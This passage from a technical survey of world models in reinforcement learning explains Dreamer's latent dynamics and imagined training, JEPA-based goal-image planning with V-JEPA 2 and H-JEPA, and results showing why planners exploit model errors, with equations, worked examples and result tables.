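- The deterministic part, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), is a memory that the network computes from the previous situation and action. The same inputs always give the same result.
- The random part, zₜ, covers what the memory leaves open. When the agent has a real observation xₜ, an encoder draws zₜ from q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). In imagination there is no observation, so a predictor draws it from p(zₜ | hₜ).

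Suppose a robot is about to open a door. Its position and speed follow from what it has done so far, so the deterministic part of the model can carry them. The robot's past actions don't determine whether somebody is standing behind the door. During real operation, the camera image shows whether someone is there. In imagination, the model samples one possibility, and another rollout from the same starting point may sample the other.

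From hₜ and zₜ together, the model predicts the reward, whether the episode continues and what the observation looks like. Its training loss is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred measures the errors in these three predictions. L_dyn trains the predictor to match the encoder, so that imagined situations resemble encoded real ones. L_rep trains the encoder to match the predictor, which makes the encoder's output easier to predict. L_rep has a small weight because the encoder could otherwise make prediction easy by discarding information. For the same reason, L_dyn and L_rep both stop having any effect once the mismatch is small enough.

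Dreamer's hidden state, unlike MuZero's, has to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. This uses capacity on details that may not matter, but it lets Dreamer learn from every frame, even when the agent earns no reward for a long time. Hafner and colleagues argued in *Dream to Control* that training on rewards alone could suffice with a large and varied dataset, but that observations are likely to help when data are limited and rewards are rare.

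### Practising in imagination

Dreamer trains two more networks, an actor and a critic, on imagined rollouts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of a situation under the current actor. Each rollout starts from a real moment in the agent's stored experience. The actor then chooses the actions, and the world model predicts what follows. Rollouts run for only 16 steps, which limits how far errors can build up.

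Because many tasks take far longer than 16 steps, the critic estimates the rewards that lie beyond the rollout. Dreamer combines several estimates of each situation's value. The first uses one predicted reward and the critic's estimate of everything after it, the second uses two predicted rewards before the critic's estimate, and so on to the end of the rollout. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets their weights. Raising λ shifts weight from the critic's early estimates to the world model's longer predictions.

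For example, take a rollout of three steps with rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and let the critic value the three situations it passes through at 4, 5 and 6. With γ = 0.9, the estimates are:

- after one step: 0.9 × 4 = 3.60
- after two steps: 0.81 × 5 = 4.05
- after three steps: 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 6 = 5.18

With λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the combined estimate is 4.11. If the critic valued the starting situation at 3.5, training moves that value towards 4.11 and makes the first action more likely, because it led to a better result than the critic predicted.

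The first Dreamer instead calculated how a small change in an action would change the predicted value, and adjusted the actor to raise that value. It could do this because all its parts are neural networks. DreamerV3 uses the simpler rule in the example and adds a small reward for varied actions, so the actor keeps exploring.

Much of the work on DreamerV3 went into making a single set of settings work across very different tasks. Some games give a reward of 1 and others a reward of 1,000. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.91. It also scales down large returns before training the actor, so that exploration doesn't depend on the size of a game's rewards.

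When the trained agent acts, it encodes the new observation, updates hₜ and zₜ, and draws an action from the actor. Hafner and colleagues write that this happens "without lookahead planning". The world model still runs, but only to track the situation. It doesn't compare candidate actions, so it can't catch a bad choice by the actor before the agent carries it out. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses "external inference" for this use of the model and "internal inference" for imagined rollouts.

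### Results in simulations and on robots

The first Dreamer learned 20 simulated control tasks from images. Its average score was 823 after 5 million steps, while D4PG, the best system without a world model, averaged 786 after 100 million. PlaNet, an earlier system with a similar world model, scored 332. PlaNet searched through its model before acting but counted only the rewards within its horizon, while Dreamer's critic estimated the rewards beyond it. The comparison therefore does not show that training in imagination is generally better than planning at decision time. In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues found that the critic made Dreamer's results depend much less on the length of imagined rollouts.

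DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. According to Hafner and colleagues, it outperformed methods that experts had tuned for particular fields. Larger versions scored higher and needed less interaction to learn a task.

DreamerV3 is best known for collecting diamonds in *Minecraft*, a game in which players explore a random landscape, gather materials and make tools. Mining a diamond takes an iron pickaxe, and to make one, a player must first gather wood, then make a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe and a furnace. DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds without human recordings or a hand-designed series of lessons. It learned from about 1,400 hours of its own play, with simplified crafting commands and direct information about its inventory.

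Hafner and colleagues call this result reliable, but *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which adds a different memory network to the system, says DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally. Both claims may be true, because Hafner and colleagues counted how many trained agents ever found a diamond, and an agent can find one during training but still fail in most attempts.

*DayDreamer* (2022) applied the Dreamer algorithm to four physical robots. The robots learned from scratch in the real world, without a hand-built simulator, using the same settings for walking, handling objects and navigation. A wheeled robot learned to reach a target from camera images alone, although the system had to infer the robot's ambiguous orientation. Practice inside the world model made such learning feasible on real machines, but the robots still had to keep collecting real experience, which could correct the model when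 it was wrong.

### Dreamer 4: practice without the real game

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) removed all practice in the real environment from training. Dreamer 4 learned *Minecraft* from recordings of paid human players. The researchers collected 2,541 hours of play and held back 10% for evaluation. The recordings include video, mouse and keyboard actions, and events such as mining a log. The researchers see learning from recordings as an approach that robotics could follow, because a partly trained robot can be dangerous.

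The new world model is much larger than DreamerV3's, with 2 billion parameters. It starts each new frame as random noise and turns it into a prediction in four passes, which is fast enough to run the learned game at normal speed on one graphics processor. Training has three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict the recorded video from past frames and actions.
2. The system learns to imitate the players' actions for 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore, and to predict when a task succeeds.
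3. The policy practises these tasks in the world model. The rollouts start from recorded situations, and the predicted successes serve as rewards.

Two training choices keep the world model from becoming too optimistic. When training the video predictions in the second phase, the researchers left out the half of the training sequences that show players completing one of the tasks, because a model trained mostly on successes may predict success too readily. They also prevented the video predictions from using information about the current task. Otherwise the model might learn that trees fall when the task is to collect wood, whether or not the player hits them.

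To check whether the learned game responds properly to actions, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player could complete 14 of them in Dreamer 4's world model, compared with five in the large version of Oasis, the best earlier *Minecraft* model available for testing. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis would add whole structures the player hadn't built. A policy that practised in such a model could earn rewards for work it had not done.

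### How much imagined practice added

The researchers then tested the policies in the real game. Each one played 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, starting with nothing in a random world. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which a policy obtained each item. VPT is an earlier agent from OpenAI that learned to imitate 270,000 hours of online video. The next three columns show policies that imitated the recorded players: one started from scratch, one from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and one from Dreamer 4's world model.

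| Item | VPT | Imitation from scratch | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
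| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | never | never | never | never | 0.7 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of practising in imagination, because both policies start from the same world model. Practice made no real difference to the early items, which imitation already obtained almost every time. It raised the success rate for an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to reach one in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

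A large part of the world model's benefit came before any imagined practice. Imitation from scratch reached an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes. Starting from the world model added 16.3 percentage points, and imagined practice then added another 12.1. Learning to predict video had evidently taught the network things about the game that helped it choose actions. Ha and Schmidhuber had seen a similar effect in a car-racing game, where the policy practised in the game itself. Its score rose from 632 to 906 when it could use the world model's memory, even without running any rollouts.

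During the test, Dreamer 4 was also given its tasks in order from a fixed list, which began with mining ten logs, crafting 20 planks and making a crafting table, and ended with the diamond. It had to learn how to carry out each task, but not discover the order. Without task instructions, imitation from the world model reached the iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes. VPT had no such instructions, which partly explains its poor results.

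Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find a diamond after learning from recordings alone, but it did so in only seven episodes out of 1,000. When it succeeded, it took about 20 minutes, roughly as long as experienced human players need. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the world model is far from a complete copy of the game. It uses only the last 9.6 seconds of video, and items in the inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time.

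### Actions missing from the recordings

Recordings show only the consequences of the actions people took. Suppose a warehouse robot's recordings show it driving around shelves but never pushing one. The world model then has no direct evidence of whether a pushed shelf would slide or fall over. If it predicts that the shelf slides, pushing looks like a useful shortcut, and the policy may learn to do it. DreamerV3 would eventually push a real shelf during training and add the fall to its data. A system trained like Dreamer 4 would first knock over a real shelf after training, once it was deployed.

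Dreamer 4 reduces this risk by keeping the policy close to imitation. It keeps a copy of the policy from before imagined practice and penalizes differences from it. The penalty is 0.3 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If there are two possible actions and practice raises the probability of one from 20% to 50%, the penalty is about 0.07. If the players almost never chose that action and its probability rises from 0.1% to 50%, the penalty is about 0.83, twelve times as much.

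This makes it harder for the policy to exploit the world model with strange actions or to discover good actions that the players never tried. The policy rarely tests such actions even in imagination, because it starts out as an imitator and chooses the actions in its own rollouts. Dreamer 4 can still outperform the players it learned from by choosing more consistently among familiar actions or combining them more efficiently. The gains in speed and in the later items fit this explanation, though the experiments do not test it directly.

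Some of what the world model learns about actions carries over to places it has seen only on video. Hafner and colleagues gave it videos of all parts of *Minecraft* but supplied the players' actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape. They then tested it in the Nether and the End, two regions with very different scenery. On two measures of image similarity, it achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement it gained from having the actions for all regions. In another experiment, they supplied actions for only 100 hours of the video, and the model achieved 85% and 100% of the full improvement on the same measures.

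These results suggest that a robot's world model could learn much of what it needs from ordinary video, which is easier to collect than video with recorded actions. But the test covered familiar actions in scenery the model had seen only in videos without recorded actions. In an earlier trial without any videos of the Nether, its predictions there were poor. The experiment also didn't test actions that appear in no recording, like pushing the shelf.

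Other methods that learn from recordings apply a penalty when the world model is uncertain. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of real practice to correct the model. That would bring back some of the danger and expense that Dreamer 4 avoids, but far less than training a robot from scratch would.

*DreamTest* (2026) adapts Dreamer's recurrent model to look for failures in trained agents. The adapted model starts from a proposed test situation, imitates the agent's actions and predicts whether the agent would fail. A tester can use it to screen many situations without running each one in the real environment. Its predictions can be wrong, so a predicted failure still needs a real test, and a situation it wrongly predicts is safe may never be tested.

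## Planning toward a goal image with V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA

A user can also give a robot its goal as a photograph of the finished task, such as a cup in its new place. The planner then searches for actions that the world model predicts will lead to a similar picture. Unlike MuZero and Dreamer, this planner needs no rewards, and the user can set a new task for the same world model by supplying a new picture.

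The main systems of this kind are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a type of network that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 as part of a design for autonomous machines. A JEPA turns an image into a latent representation and learns to predict the representations of images it has not yet received. Unlike Dreamer's world model, it does not have to reconstruct the image.

One of these systems, V-JEPA 2, has planned actions for real robot arms. Almost all the other evidence comes from simulated tasks and from 2026 preprints that other researchers have had little time to check.

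### Predicting and scoring in latent space

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a billion-parameter encoder to fill in missing parts of videos, using 22 million public videos and images. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict what follows from a robot's movements. This network learned from less than 62 hours of Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. The researchers gave it no information about which task a person was attempting or whether the attempt succeeded.

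The prediction works as follows:

- The encoder E turns a camera image x into a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, z = E(x).
- Seven numbers, s, describe the arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action a is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next, a quarter of a second later.
- The predictor P takes the grids, arm states and actions so far and outputs the grid for the next image.

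The first term of the training loss is the average absolute difference between the predicted grid and the encoder's grid for the real next image. The second term measures the same difference after a two-step rollout, so the predictor also learns to work from its own slightly wrong output.

To plan, the encoder turns the goal picture into a grid z_g. The score of a plan with T actions is the distance between the predicted final grid and the goal's grid:

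distance = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. The plan with the smallest distance wins.

Accurate prediction does not guarantee that this distance measures progress. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that two world models can both predict perfectly yet differ in which of two states they place closer to a third. Suppose one predicted outcome differs from the goal by (3, 0) in latent space and another by (0, 4), so the first is closer. Halving the second coordinate everywhere, in both the encoder and the predictor, leaves every prediction as accurate as before but puts the second outcome at distance 2, closer than the first.

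Whether latent distance misleads a planner depends on the task. Sommer and Schilling tested it with LeWorldModel, a smaller JEPA. In a simulation of two rooms joined by a doorway, a point just behind the wall is close but takes a long detour to reach. There, a planner using latent distance as its score reached 13.3% of goals that were 100 steps away, compared with 73.0% when it used a learned estimate of the steps remaining. On a two-link arm with no obstacles, latent distance did better than the learned estimate, 98.7% against 88.0%.

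### Sampling and gradient descent

V-JEPA 2 uses the cross-entropy method to search for an action sequence. It first samples candidate sequences, drawing each number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After each round, it resets the mean and variance to those of the few sequences with the smallest predicted distances. After the last round, it uses the mean as its plan.

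Other planners use gradient descent on the actions. They compute gradients through the world model, as the first Dreamer did to train its actor, but use them to change the plan itself. The planner repeatedly shifts all the actions a little in the direction that reduces the predicted distance. It usually starts from many random action sequences at once and keeps the best result.

For example, suppose a gripper should move 8 cm and the predicted cost is (a − 8)², where a is the distance it moves in cm. A sampler that tries 2, 5, 7 and 12 cm gets costs of 36, 9, 1 and 16. If it keeps the best two, its next samples centre on their average, 6 cm. Gradient descent can start from 2 cm, where the slope of the cost is 2 × (2 − 8) = −12. With a step size of 0.1, it moves to 3.2 cm, where the slope is −9.6, and then to 4.16 cm.

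The sampler uses only the scores, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon, so long plans need very many samples. Each rollout gives gradient descent a direction for changing every action. However, gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, and it needs the model's gradients to be accurate as well as its scores.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC, without further training, on Franka robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid recordings. The planner used images from one uncalibrated camera and planned only one step ahead. It sampled 800 actions in each of ten rounds, the robot carried out the resulting action, and the planner then planned again. The researchers capped each movement at about 13 cm because larger ones were unusual in the training data.

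Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere requires a detour, so planning one step ahead is not enough. The researchers therefore supplied two intermediate images, one showing the object in the gripper and the other showing it near its destination. The planner used the first image as its goal for four steps, the second for ten, and the final goal image for four.

The researchers compared the planner with Octo, a policy trained to imitate more than a million recorded robot trajectories. They had trained Octo further on all of Droid. The table shows success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

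| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Planning with a world model did much better than imitation on most of these tasks, in rooms that weren't in the model's training data. The individual success rates are imprecise because each comes from few trials. Eight successes in ten, for example, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. This imprecision may be why the arm seems better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one.

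A separate measurement may explain why grasping was harder than reaching. For a situation where the correct action was a 10 cm movement, the researchers computed the model's predicted distance for many alternatives. The predicted distance was smallest for a movement of about 5 cm in the right direction. When the arm only has to reach a position, it can cover the rest in further steps, and in three reaching tests it always ended within 4 cm of the goal. A grasp leaves less room for error because the gripper can miss the rim of a cup, and it must open wide enough to fit around the box.

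V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action, so the 18 steps of a pick-and-place trial needed almost five minutes of planning. Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action and more than an hour per trial. With Cosmos, the robot reached the goal position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Cosmos had only a tenth as many samples to choose from, however, so the comparison is better evidence of the two models' speed than of their accuracy.

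The results also depended on help from the experimenters. The robot's base was often outside the picture, so the model had to infer which way the arm's axes pointed. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. A person who supplies a picture of the cup in the gripper has also done part of the planning.

### H-JEPA's levels and subgoals

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model that generates its own intermediate goals. The model has up to four levels, which are trained together, and each has its own encoder, predictor and latent space. In the simulated tasks, one prediction at level 1 covers five simulator time steps, and this span doubles at each higher level, to 10, 20 and 40. The upper levels plan with macro-actions, each a set of four numbers that summarizes a series of actions at the level below.

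With three levels, planning runs from the top down:

1. Level 3 encodes the current image and the goal image. It uses gradient descent to find macro-actions whose predicted end point is close to the goal.
2. The first state that level 3 predicts along the way becomes the subgoal for level 2, which searches for a shorter plan to reach it.
3. The first state in level 2's plan becomes the subgoal for level 1, which searches for actual motor commands.
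4. The robot carries out the first commands, and all levels plan again from a new image.

The clearest gain came in a simulated maze for an "ant", a four-legged robot with eight motorized joints. The planner received a small camera image of the maze and measurements of the ant's joints. LeWorldModel, used as the single-level version, reached the goal in 18% of trials. Success rose to 39% with two levels and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. The three-level planner also used less computation than the single-level one.

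Zhang and colleagues found that the extra levels help because they drop the positions of the ant's legs, which swing back and forth too quickly to predict far ahead, and keep the ant's place in the maze. Distance at level 3 therefore mostly measures how far the ant still has to go. At level 1, the distance to the goal was the same from almost everywhere except near the goal, so gradient descent had no slope to follow.

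A better distance measure explains only part of the gain. A single-level search that measured distance in the upper levels of the three-level model had a success rate of at most 22%. A hierarchy whose levels all shared one latent space achieved a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate. Most of the improvement therefore required subgoals, and subgoals worked better when each level had its own latent space.

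Hierarchies with three or four levels did poorly on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block onto a target. Two levels did at least as well as one, but giving the planner more computation did not rescue the three-level model. The likely cause is a shortage of training data. Each training clip must cover several top-level steps, so it must be at least 61 time steps long for three levels and 121 for four. Push-T recordings average only 125 time steps, so each pass through the data gave the three-level model 58% as many clips as the single-level model, and the four-level model only 14%. The hierarchy with a shared latent space trained on the same clips and failed in the same way, which fits this explanation.

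Zhang and colleagues also trained H-JEPA on Droid. At first, its plans were useless. Each recording shows a different room that hardly changes during the recording, so the encoder could make prediction easy by representing the room and leaving out the robot. The researchers then added a loss that trains a network to infer the action from two successive latent states, which is impossible unless the states contain information about the robot. With this loss, the plans resembled the human operators' movements, and adding a second level made them closer. But the researchers only compared planned paths with recorded ones, and no robot carried out the plans.

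### When further search improves only the prediction

H-JEPA's planner gives inconsistent results. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, ran it three times on the same 50 ant-maze tasks with the same frozen world model, changing only the random actions the search starts from. It solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks. Almost half of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and 46 of the 50 succeeded at least once. The world model was evidently good enough for the planner to solve nearly every task, but the search did not find the solution reliably. Giving the lowest level five times as many starting points did not help; the average success rate was 70%.

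To see what the search was doing, the researchers stopped it at different points and ran the plan it had reached. In each of 720 situations, they kept the subgoal fixed and ran every plan from the same starting point, which the simulator can restore exactly. They then compared the predicted error, the squared latent distance between the predicted end point and the subgoal, with the executed error, the same distance measured from where the ant actually ended up.

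| Gradient steps | Executed error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

The first ten steps improved the plans. Over the next 80, the executed error rose slightly while the predicted error kept falling. Optimism, the gap between the two, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7. By the end, the model predicted an error of about 6.7 for plans whose executed error was 23.4.

Liu and colleagues then asked whether the same frozen model could still tell good plans from bad ones. In each of 300 saved situations, they collected eight plans from each of three sources:

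- recorded action sequences that started from a similar situation;
- proposals from a network that had learned from the recordings which actions lead from one state to another;
- the winners of eight separate gradient searches of up to 90 steps.

They carried out every plan and measured how well the model's ranking agreed with the actual ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none. With eight plans, picking at random finds the best one 12.5% of the time.

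| Source of plans | Rank correlation | How often the model picked the best plan | Executed error of its pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |
| Long gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

The model's ranking of recorded actions and learned proposals was useful but far from perfect. Its ranking of the outputs of long search was worthless. Even a good ranking does not guarantee a good plan. Nobody had chosen the recorded actions for the current goal, so the best of the eight was often still a poor plan.

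The correlation may have fallen partly because the eight best plans from the same search lead to similar outcomes, leaving smaller differences for the model to detect. That would not explain the average optimism of 17.4, however, so the search had found plans that the model overrates.

In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in H-JEPA models on Push-T. Gradient search reached a predicted objective value of 16.9 (lower is better), against 73.7 for a learned proposer that stayed close to the recorded actions. If the model had been right, gradient search should have succeeded much more often, but it succeeded in 42% of episodes and the proposer in 48%.

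### Why ranking plans asks less of a model than improving them

The difference follows from a short calculation, which Liu and colleagues sketch. Write ε(a) for the model's optimism about plan a, so that

C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a)

where both C terms are costs, and lower is better. To choose between plans a and b, the planner compares their predicted costs:

C_pred(a) − C_pred(b) = [C_true(a) − C_true(b)] − [ε(a) − ε(b)]

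When the model chooses between two plans, only the difference between its errors in predicting their costs matters. If the true costs are 4 and 7 and the model underestimates both by 3, it predicts 1 and 4 and still picks the better plan. It picks the worse plan only if it underestimates that plan's cost by over 3 points more than the other's.

The same reasoning limits the damage when there are many plans. Let p be the plan that the planner picks and b the one that is really best. Since the planner picked p, C_pred(p) is no higher than C_pred(b), and therefore

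C_true(p) − C_true(b) ≤ ε(p) − ε(b)

The planner's choice is worse than the best candidate plan by at most the difference between the model's largest and smallest errors across the candidates. The planner can therefore choose well even when the model's errors are large, as long as they are similar for all the candidates.

Gradient descent uses the slope of the predicted cost instead:

−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a)

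The first term on the right improves the plan, and the second increases the model's optimism. Gradient descent follows their sum and cannot separate them. Once the plan is near a true optimum, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second can dominate. This matches the ant maze, where the first ten steps helped and the later ones mostly increased optimism.

Errors too small to affect a ranking can still have steep slopes. In the gripper example, the true cost was (a − 8)². Suppose the model's error is ε(a) = 0.1 × sin(100a). This error never exceeds 0.1, so it cannot reverse the order of two plans whose true costs differ by more than 0.2. But its slope swings between −10 and 10. Near 6 cm the true slope is about −4, so the predicted slope ranges from about −14 to 6. Where it is positive, gradient descent moves the gripper away from the goal.

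Sampling can still exploit the model's errors. The cross-entropy method doesn't compute gradients, but each round moves its samples towards the plans that scored well, including any that did so only because of model error. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which the method exploited the upper level of a two-level world model. The bound above also weakens as the planner compares more varied plans, because the gap between the largest and smallest error can only grow. A planner is safer when the model makes similar errors on all the candidate plans, which is more likely when those plans are close to the training data.

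### Letting the world model choose among learned proposals

CriticJEPA, the planner that Liu and colleagues built on these findings, keeps H-JEPA's world model and replaces the long search. At each level, a network proposes plans for reaching the current goal or subgoal. The network learned from segments of recorded trajectories, treating each segment's final state as the goal of the actions that led there. The frozen world model predicts where each proposal leads, and the planner picks the one that ends closest to the goal.

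In a second version, the planner first improves each proposal with five gradient steps. A penalty for moving away from the original proposal keeps the changes small, much as Dreamer 4 penalizes its policy for departing from the behavior it learned by imitation.

| Task | H-JEPA's gradient search | One proposal, no comparison | Best of many proposals | Best after five gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
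| Ant maze, three levels | 67.6% | 44.7% | 78.7% | 89.1% |
| Push-T, two levels | 43.3% | 34.7% | 52.0% | 57.3% |
| Push-T, three levels | 9.3% | 18.0% | 18.7% | 22.7% |
| Moving a cube, two levels | 49.3% | 100% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Four rooms, three levels | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the ant maze, comparing proposals in the world model raised success from 44.7% to 78.7%, which is strong evidence that the model is useful as a judge. The version with five gradient steps did even better, though it considered fewer proposals and used a twenty-sixth as much computation as H-JEPA's search. More gradient steps didn't always help. In a test with one model and a fixed number of proposals, success rose from 84.0% with no gradient steps to 94.7% with two, then fell to 90.7% with twenty.

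The cube task shows that a planner's success doesn't always come from its world model. A network trained to imitate the recordings solved every episode with its first proposal, so using the world model to compare alternatives could not improve the result. Gradient search through the same world model relied too heavily on its predictions and solved only half the episodes.

### RP1's imagined grasps

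If the model is wrong about something the task depends on, choosing candidates more carefully may not help. Sommer and Schilling found such a case with RP1, a neural network planner. RP1 starts with a plan of zeros. In each round, it receives the current plan, the estimated number of steps that would remain to the goal, and the gradient of that estimate, then outputs a change to the plan. Eight rounds take nine rollouts, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method in the same tests.

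RP1 learns these changes by practising inside a frozen world model, so it also learns to exploit that model's errors. In failed attempts to move a simulated cube, the researchers found that LeWorldModel predicted successful grasps where the gripper had missed, showing the cube attached to the arm. A more thorough search would only find more plans that rely on such grasps.

The researchers therefore corrected the world model, as in Sutton's Dyna. They ran the trained planner in the simulated environment for 3,600 episodes and mixed the results, including failures, in equal parts with the original recordings. They trained the world model further on this mixture, then retrained the planner inside the updated model. The success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM, a second world model.

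These raw percentages understate the change, because an arm that does nothing already scores 56% on this test. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0% and perfect play scores 100%, the scores rose from 83.4% to 88.6% and from 66.6% to 84.8%. The false grasps became much rarer but did not disappear. On validation tasks, a second round of the cycle did not improve LeWorldModel's score but raised PLDM's from 83.25% to 90.33%.

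This recipe would be harder to follow on a real robot, which would have to fail at thousands of real grasps to supply the data. Sommer and Schilling also used 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, horizon and world model to choose which saved version of RP1 to keep, although RP1's initial training needed no interaction with the environment.

### Training on actions that nobody chose

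In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) tested how much it helps to train a world model on the results of actions that the human demonstrators did not choose. The small model for Push-T receives an image and the exact positions of the pusher and the block, and it both proposes actions and predicts their results.

Pandya started with 206 human demonstrations. At every fourth recorded moment, he reset the simulator to that moment, added random noise to the next eight actions and recorded what happened. This gave 48,104 extra transitions. He trained one version of the model on the demonstrations alone and another on equal parts of demonstrations and extra transitions. He repeated the experiment 15 times.

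The two versions predicted the results of recorded actions in unseen demonstrations about equally well, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown no difference. With random actions, the alternatives cut the error in the block's position after ten steps from 14.8 to 7.1 pixels. When the models ranked 256 candidate plans in each of 1,911 situations, the rank correlation with the true costs rose from 0.49 to 0.80.

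The effect on control was large. The table shows coverage, the largest share of the target that the block covered during an episode. The planner searched among variations on a central plan, which was either the rest of its previous plan or a new one proposed by the policy.

| How the system acted | Demonstrations only | With alternative actions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, no search | 72.1% | 71.4% |
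| Search around the previous plan | 21.3% | 51.1% |
| Search around a fresh proposal | 43.8% | 78.4% |

With demonstrations alone, planning made the system much worse than its own policy, but planning around fresh proposals made it better once the alternatives were included. The choice of candidates mattered even without model error. When Pandya used the exact simulator for predictions, search around the previous plan still covered only 49.4% of the target.

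He also tested whether the proposals or the scores limited the planner. Scoring the same kind of learned proposals with the exact simulator raised coverage by 12.2 percentage points, while using better proposals with learned scores made no detectable difference. The learned scores were still far too optimistic. On average, the better model predicted that its chosen plans would bring the block 10.9 pixels closer to the target, but they brought it only 1.2 pixels closer.

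The improved planner also did not clearly beat plain imitation. A policy trained only to copy the demonstrations covered 78.3% of the target, practically the same as the planner. The planner pushed the block fully into place in 32.8% of episodes, compared with 23.3% for imitation, but this advantage disappeared when Pandya tuned the imitation policy. Diffusion Policy, a stronger imitation method, succeeded more often than the planner. In a separate door-opening test, data from noisy attempts raised the planner's success from 78.6% to 88.2%, while imitation reached 98.6%.

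To collect such alternatives with a physical block, someone would have to return the block and the pusher to the same positions and speeds before each new action.

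## What theory and controlled tests say about model error

A planner tends to pick plans that the simulator overrates, even when the simulator is right on average. If 100 plans are equally good and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring plan is overrated by about 2.5 points on average. This rises to about 3.2 points with 1,000 plans and about 3.9 with 10,000.

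In this example the optimism does no damage, because every other plan would have turned out the same. Selection also remains useful when the plans differ. If their true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the simulator's errors have standard deviation τ, picking the best-looking of 100 plans has these average effects:

- real gain over a random pick: 2.5 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)
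- optimism: 2.5 × τ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With σ = τ = 1, the planner gains 1.8 points, and the winner's score is 1.8 points too high. With a perfect simulator, the planner would have gained 2.5 points. With τ = 3, it gains only 0.8 points, and the score is 7.1 points too high. So a poor simulator can still be better than none, as long as users don't treat its scores as accurate.

Model error starts to harm planning when the simulator is less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans are familiar, with an error of 0.5 points, and the other ten are unfamiliar, with an error of 3 points, and are actually 1 point worse. The planner will still pick an unfamiliar plan more than 90% of the time, because the largest overestimates are among those ten.

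### How errors add up over the horizon

The simulation lemma bounds the gap between a policy's value in a model and its value in reality. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, and Lobel and Parr found the tightest possible form of the bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

The version here assumes that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts rewards exactly. It uses two quantities:

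- δ is the model's worst-case error. If δ is 0.01, the predicted probability of any set of next states is off by at most one percentage point, whatever the current state and action.
- H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter under a discount factor of γ. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It's also the largest total that a policy can earn.

The original lemma then becomes

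|real value − predicted value| ≤ δH(H − 1)

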